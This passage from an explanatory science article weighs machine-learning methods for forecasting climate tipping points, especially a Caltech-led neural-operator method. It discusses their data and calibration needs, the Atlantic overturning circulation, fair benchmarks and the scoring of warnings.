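The "no" for Bury and colleagues is correct because their network learns from transitions, but those transitions can come from simulations of other systems, so the method can be used on a system that no one has seen tip.

The "yes" for generality overstates how widely the Caltech-led method applies. The team tested it only on tipping under steadily changing conditions, and it would probably miss some transitions. In the food chain, for example, the populations can keep fluctuating for a long time beyond the critical value while obeying the equations exactly. Suppose a network trained at K = 0.99, where K is the amount of the basic resource that the environment can support, kept predicting the same fluctuations at K = 1. It would break the first equation by only about 1 per cent of the square of the resource population,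 so the physics loss might give no clear warning that the predator was heading for extinction.

The table also omits the information each method requires besides data. The Caltech-led method requires the most. The next table includes this information.

| Method | Training data | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning signals | None, only a pre-tipping record | Slow forcing, weak and simple noise | A trend toward instability |
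| Classifiers | Simulated runs with and without tipping | Simulations that resemble the target | A probability or type of tipping |
| Reservoir computers with a parameter input | Pre-tipping data at several parameter values | The parameter, or an estimate of it | The critical parameter value |
| Patel and Ott | Pre-tipping data | A time signal and careful tuning | A forecast through the tipping point |
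| Caltech-led method | Pre-tipping data, with more for calibration | A physical law and, in three of four tests, the future forcing | A date at a fixed lead time |

No method is best in every case. If researchers can measure the control parameter but do not know the equations, a reservoir computer is the more natural choice. If they know a conservation law and have detailed fields, the RNO and its alarm have an advantage, as the wing test shows most clearly. For noisy systems with good simulations, a classifier requires fewer assumptions about how a system approaches tipping.

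### What a fair comparison would contain

No shared benchmark compares these families of methods. Even on Lorenz-63, where the Caltech-led team used the same drifting parameter as Patel and Ott, the results don't show which method is better, because the Caltech-led team's RNO had more training runs and its alarm used the equations and the future value of ρ.

A fair test would give every method the same runs and the same information. For example, the methods could be tested once with the control parameter and once without it. Another round could supply a physical law, which the reservoir method could use in a hybrid model and the Caltech-led method in its alarm. That round should also include direct simulation with slightly wrong coefficients, since a network is of little use if it forecasts no better than the equations it relies on.

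The runs would need to include all three causes of tipping, and many cases in which conditions drift just as far without tipping. Otherwise, a method could score well by predicting tipping whenever conditions are unfamiliar. The runs should also vary in how fast conditions change, so that a method cannot succeed by learning one schedule. Researchers should also test simple rules, such as predicting the average tipping date or warning at a fixed parameter value, to see how much of the task is difficult. They would also have to train each network several times, from different random starting weights.

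How warnings are scored matters just as much. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a warning needs a deadline before anyone can measure its skill, because "this system will tip" can never be proved wrong without one. They also want the score to reflect the consequences of both false alarms and missed tipping points. If an action has no downside and helps whenever a system tips, people should take it without waiting for a warning.

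The relative harm of missed events and false alarms can change which method ranks higher. Suppose one run in ten tips within the forecast horizon. Method A catches 95 per cent of these events but gives a false alarm in 30 per cent of the other runs. Method B catches 80 per cent, with false alarms in 5 per cent. If a missed event does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the average harm per run is 0.37 for A and 0.45 for B, counting one false alarm as 1. If it does only 10 times as much, the averages are 0.32 for A and 0.25 for B. Someone protecting a coastline and someone flying a drone may therefore need different methods, even if their systems are equally predictable.

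## What would it take to forecast a tipping point in the real climate?

To forecast a tipping point in the real climate, the Caltech-led method would need detailed data from before the event, a physical law to check, a projection of future conditions, and enough lead time for people to act. In the team's tests, simulations supplied the data, the law and the future conditions. Much less is available for the real climate, and data is the most obvious shortage.

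### Forty years of records

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues cite about forty years of ERA5 data as the historical record of the climate. ERA5 is a reanalysis, which reconstructs the past state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a weather model. Forty years contain about 114 separate intervals of 128 days, the length used in the cloud test. These would give about 113 training pairs, but the team suggests using 1,000 to 10,000. Collecting that many at this rate would take about 350 to 3,500 years.

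ERA5 now goes back to 1940, which raises the number of intervals to about 245. But observations were much sparser before weather satellites, especially over the oceans, so the early decades are less reliable.

Counting pairs also makes the record look longer than it is. In the cloud test, each training example ran for up to 15 intervals, five to warm up the network's memory and ten to predict. Forty years of data contain only seven non-overlapping sequences of that length. The forecaster also has to set aside some data for calibration. Even if all 114 intervals served as independent calibration samples, the team's formula could not guarantee a false-positive rate below 18 per cent per forecast (with δ = 0.001).

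The data also have to be detailed enough. ERA5's grid points are about 30 km apart, while the turbulence that sustains a deck of low cloud occurs at a scale of about 10 metres. A network could still learn the average effect of that turbulence, which the five-equation cloud model also represents, but only if the coarse data contain enough information to determine it.

### Getting more training data

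The easiest way to get more pairs is to let the intervals overlap, but this adds very little new information. If a new pair starts every day, forty years give more than 14,000 pairs, which exceeds even the team's higher estimate, but pairs that start a day apart share 255 of their 256 days. Overlap also makes the calibration look better than it is. If a forecaster treated all these pairs as independent samples, the formula would allow an α of about 0.016, when the 114 separate intervals justify only 0.18.

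Another remedy is to treat many locations as separate examples of the same system. A hundred patches of ocean would turn 113 pairs into 11,300. This suits low clouds, because the same processes operate in many places, and a warm patch may show how a cooler one will behave later. But neighbouring patches share much of their weather, so a hundred patches provide less than a hundred times as much information. They also have almost the same carbon dioxide level, so none of them shows how a cloud deck behaves at 1,000 ppm. This remedy cannot be used for the Atlantic circulation, because there is only one.

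Climate models can supply far more data. A single 300-year run contains about 856 intervals, so a dozen runs would provide roughly 10,000 pairs, some from warmer conditions that nobody has observed. But the network would also learn the model's errors, which could be large for low clouds. In Singer's model, a 7 per cent change in one exchange rate moved the tipping point from 1,900 to 750 ppm.

Forecasters could train the network on climate models first and then on observations. The observations might correct its errors about today's climate but cannot correct those about a much warmer one. They would also have to set the alarm threshold from real observations, because a threshold from simulated data carries no guarantee for the real climate. The shortage of calibration data would therefore remain.

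### A law that the records obey

The network has to predict every quantity in the law that the alarm checks, or the forecaster has to supply it. Conservation of salt in the North Atlantic is an example. For a large volume of water in the north, it takes roughly this form:

V dS/dt = q(S_in − S) − S₀F

V is the volume, S its average salinity, q the flow of water through it, and S_in the salinity of the water flowing in. F is the fresh water that rain, rivers and melting ice add, minus evaporation, and S₀ is a typical salinity of 35 grams per kilogram.

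Suppose the records leave out 0.1 Sv of fresh water, or 100,000 cubic metres per second. If V is 10 million cubic kilometres, the two sides of the equation will differ by about 0.011 grams per kilogram per year, even if everything else is right. As in the Lorenz test with the wrong coefficients, calibration can account for a constant mismatch. But if Greenland melts faster and the records leave out more of the water each decade, the mismatch will grow and could set off a false alarm.

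Reanalyses have a similar problem. Their weather model drifts from reality, and the software keeps correcting it toward new observations. These corrections add or remove heat and water without any corresponding physical process, so the reconstructed past does not obey the conservation laws exactly. The corrections can also change when a new satellite begins operating, so a sudden rise in the physics loss might reflect a change in the instruments.

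Averaged data can also violate a law that holds at every moment, and many climate archives store monthly averages. Suppose the flow is 10 units one month and 20 the next, and the salinity difference is 1 and then 3. The average salt transport is (10 × 1 + 20 × 3)/2, or 35, but multiplying the average flow by the average salinity difference gives 15 × 2, or 30.

### Future emissions and lead time

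In three of the team's four tests, the physics check used the true future path of the changing conditions. For the real climate, forecasters would have to use an emissions scenario instead, and any alarm would depend on that scenario. They could repeat the check for several scenarios, but none would include the timing of future volcanic eruptions.

A more serious limitation is that the RNO only continues the drift it infers from past states, so its forecast is the same whether emissions keep rising or stop tomorrow, and only the check would differ. Governments would want to know whether cutting emissions could prevent the event. To answer that, the network would need emissions as an input and would have to train on several emissions paths, but history provides only one.

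The lead time would also have to be much longer than the 2.45 years in the cloud test, which used a model where carbon dioxide grows by 10 per cent a year. Replacing an energy system or protecting a coastline can take decades. The table shows what a 30-year lead time would require with different intervals.

| Interval | Separate intervals in 40 years of records | Steps in a 30-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
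| 30 days | 487 | 365 |
| 128 days | 114 | 86 |
| 1 year | 40 | 30 |
| 5 years | 8 | 6 |

Shorter intervals provide more training data, but they increase the number of steps in the forecast by the same proportion. Whatever the interval, a 30-year forecast needs three-quarters as many steps as there are intervals in the record. In the cloud test, the network trained on 45 complete runs and then made seven predictions in a row.

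A long lead time also leaves less data for calibration. To serve as an example of normal behaviour, a calibration forecast has to cover a period that has already passed without tipping. With 40 years of records and a 30-year lead time, it must start within the first ten years. The warm-up takes nearly two of those years, which leaves about 23 starting points at 128-day spacing. Even if these were independent, the smallest usable α would be about 0.41.

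### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north. The northern water then becomes less dense and less likely to sink, which weakens the circulation further. This feedback is the main reason scientists suspect a tipping point. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues list a collapse of the circulation among possible climate tipping points but did not test their method on it.

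The direct record of the Atlantic overturning circulation is short. RAPID, a line of moored instruments across the Atlantic at about 26°N, has measured the circulation continuously since 2004, which gives a little over 22 years of data, or about 64 intervals of 128 days. For earlier periods, researchers have to infer the circulation's strength from other evidence, such as sea surface temperature.

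One such estimate, published in 2023 by the siblings Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen, drew wide attention. From sea surface temperatures since 1870, they calculated that a collapse of the circulation was most likely around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095. *What Is a Tipping Point, Exactly?* (Subrahmanyam, 2026) recounts how their prediction led the journalist Gregory Barber to the subject. Barber first planned a story about the two scientists, but decided that readers needed an explanation of tipping points more.

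Other scientists dispute the date for several reasons. Sea surface temperature also responds to the atmosphere, so it is an imperfect measure of the circulation. Early ship measurements were sparse, and changes in their number can alter the variance and autocorrelation that the calculation relies on. The calculation also assumes a fold bifurcation, which may not be the right kind for the Atlantic.

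Extrapolation then magnifies small errors. Suppose the square of the recovery rate, which falls in roughly a straight line near a fold, went from 1.0 to 0.7 over 150 years of steady change. The line would reach zero after another 350 years. A present value of 0.6 would shorten that to 225 years, and 0.8 would lengthen it to 600. In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues examined how such uncertainties affect the Atlantic estimate and obtained tipping dates from 2050 to 8065. Their result shows that these records cannot date a collapse, but it does not show that the circulation is safe.

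Deep learning has done much better on simulated oceans. *Deep Learning Surrogates for Emulating Stochastic Climate Tipping Dynamics* used models that divide the ocean into four or six large boxes exchanging heat and fresh water. Its neural network received the first 50 years of a six-box run and forecast the next several centuries. It correctly predicted 97.7 per cent of 389 collapses of the Atlantic circulation.

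Among the collapses that the network caught, the correlation between predicted and true dates was 0.934 when it also received the future random changes in fresh water, which no real forecaster could know. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.860. If collapse dates had a standard deviation of 200 years, typical errors would be about 70 and 100 years, respectively, even after correcting for any consistent bias. These errors would be much too large to predict a collapse to within a few decades, but the network could still help identify which conditions lead to collapse.

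The task was also easier than a real forecast. The network was given a complete 50-year record of flows, temperatures and salinities, more than twice as long as the RAPID record, along with the settings of the model that produced it. It had also trained on nearly 25,000 runs, each with at least one collapse.

The researchers do not report a false-alarm rate for the six-box test, which matters because few runs tipped. When they chose the model's settings at random, only about 1.5 per cent of runs tipped in either the Atlantic or the Pacific. If a forecaster caught all of these but also gave a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other runs, about three in four alarms would be false.

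Results from a full climate model are less encouraging. In *Early Warning of Ocean Tipping Points*, Prime and Sinha (2026) applied an existing network, designed to work on many kinds of system, to a large set of projections from HadGEM3, a British climate model. The projections run from 1950 to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. Prime and Sinha used a statistical method to find abrupt changes in the North Atlantic, then gave the network only the data from before each change.

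The network did much better in the Labrador Sea than in the nearby Irminger Sea. Its most useful inputs were sea surface height and the depth to which surface water mixes. Sea surface height would be a practical input because satellites have measured it since the early 1990s. Prime and Sinha conclude that current deep-learning models cannot yet detect tipping points robustly, but see promise in networks built specifically for ocean data.

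Scoring in such tests also needs care because, as Börner and Dijkstra point out, some abrupt changes are not tipping events. A network could otherwise be penalized for failing to predict an event that was only a direct response to an abrupt change in conditions.

Chance limits how well any method can forecast a tipping point. In *Probabilistic prediction of tipping points in Earth system with deep learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that only some runs of their Atlantic model tipped, even though all had the same forcing.

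### Conditions outside the training data

Anandkumar and her coauthors contrast stationary systems with non-stationary ones such as the climate. Weather forecasting is close to the stationary case because carbon dioxide, at its recent rate of about 2.5 ppm a year, rises by less than 0.1 ppm during a ten-day forecast. At the same rate, it rises by 75 ppm in 30 years. Success at forecasting next week's weather is therefore weak evidence that a network can forecast a changed climate.

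Even weather can go beyond a model's training data. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* (2025) describes how researchers from Chicago, New York University and the University of California Santa Cruz tested this with FourCastNet, a weather model built on neural operators that Anandkumar and Azizzadenesheli helped to develop. When the researchers removed all hurricanes of Category 3 and above from the training data, the network still forecast ordinary weather well but underestimated the strength of Category 5 storms.

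The researchers also removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin. The network still showed some skill at forecasting strong storms there, apparently because it had learned from those in other basins. This supports training on many locations, at least for events that have already happened somewhere.

The hurricane result suggests that the physics-loss alarm could miss a bad forecast, because a storm that is too weak may still be physically possible, and its physics loss could stay low. Similarly, a network trained without examples of the Atlantic circulation collapsing might predict a somewhat weaker circulation that satisfies the salt equation.

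The method could also raise false alarms. In 2024, Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues reported that NeuralGCM, a climate model that combines a physical solver with neural networks, does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. If the RNO has the same limitation, warming alone could cause a false alarm. To prevent this, forecasters would need training data from warmer climates that have not tipped, which only climate models can provide.

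### One program predicting another

A week after Caltech's announcement, Willis Eschenbach (2026) objected on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That? that the team had only used one program to predict another. The post, *Models Model Modeled Tipping Points*, compares this to simulating a horse race and then writing a second program to pick the simulated winner. The second program could predict the simulated races very well and still be useless at a real racecourse.

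All the data in the paper came from simulations. In the cloud test, the data and the evaluation were especially closely linked, because the same mixing formulas were used to generate the data and to judge the forecasts. Forecasting was still difficult in one respect, because the network's training data ended before the tipping point.

*Deep Learning Surrogates for Emulating Stochastic Climate Tipping Dynamics* points out that the short instrumental record contains nothing comparable to these abrupt transitions, so nobody has been able to test whether today's climate models can predict them. A forecast is therefore useful only if the network correctly predicts the climate model and the model tips when the real climate would. The Caltech-led tests provide evidence only about whether the network predicts the model.

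Forecasts of an event nobody has observed, such as a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, can be tested in advance only in simulation, where the right answer is known. Simulated tests can also rule methods out. The Transformers that Zhai and colleagues tested, for example, never predicted a collapse, even in simple simulated systems. A method that cannot forecast a simplified climate, with perfect data and known laws, has little chance with the real one, though passing such a test doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

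This reply works better for the clouds than for the wing. Engineers can repeatedly stall a real wing in a wind tunnel, so they don't need to rely on simulations alone. Wind-tunnel measurements would be noisy and incomplete, and knowledge of the flow would be imperfect. A climate forecaster would face the same problems.

### A harder test with many climate models

The Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP) could provide a much harder simulated test. Its climate-modelling groups run the same experiments on different models. In some runs the planet warms steadily, in others the warming stops at a chosen level, and in others it reverses.

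Runs with steady warming would show whether the alarm comes before a transition. Runs in which the warming stops would help measure false alarms, because the climate moves into unfamiliar conditions and may then stay there without tipping. They could also reveal delayed tipping. Börner and Dijkstra consider this possible when conditions change about as fast as the system can respond, as they often do under present climate change. Runs that reverse the warming would show whether the change is easy to undo.

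The variety of models is the most useful feature for this purpose, because researchers could train the RNO on all but one model, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each model. A network that could not transfer from one climate model to another would probably not transfer to the real climate. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because climate models share some assumptions and errors. Some models may also not tip at all, which would leave fewer events for testing.

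For the alarm to work, the groups would have to save all the terms of at least one physical law, at intervals short enough to avoid the averaging problem and in the same format for every model. José Licón-Saláiz, TIPMIP's data manager, recently joined the panel that helps standardise how climate-modelling groups name variables and publish data, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK).

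### What the UN's scientific advisers recommend

The June 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board does not depend on forecasting exact dates. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which helped produce it, says that the timing and thresholds of individual tipping points remain uncertain, but that the risks generally increase with warming. The institute also cites a 2025 assessment that warming has probably already passed the estimated tipping range for tropical coral reefs, and that the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest may be at risk below 2°C of warming.

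The United Nations University adds that one tipping event can destabilise other parts of the Earth system. According to its summary, the brief calls for better ways to anticipate these risks, for decisions even when uncertainty is high, and for the capacity to gather and combine many kinds of scientific evidence. A tested warning method could provide some of that evidence, but neither institution's summary mentions AI forecasting or the Caltech-led method. The brief came out almost four months before Caltech's announcement, although the team's preprint had been public since 2023.

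If any further warming raises the risk, governments have a reason to cut emissions without waiting for a tipping-point forecast. A date would be more useful for adaptation, which can waste money if done too early and leave people unprotected if done too late. London's Thames Barrier began operating about 30 years after the flood that prompted it, so a warning several decades ahead could be valuable for a similar project even if the date were wrong by several years.
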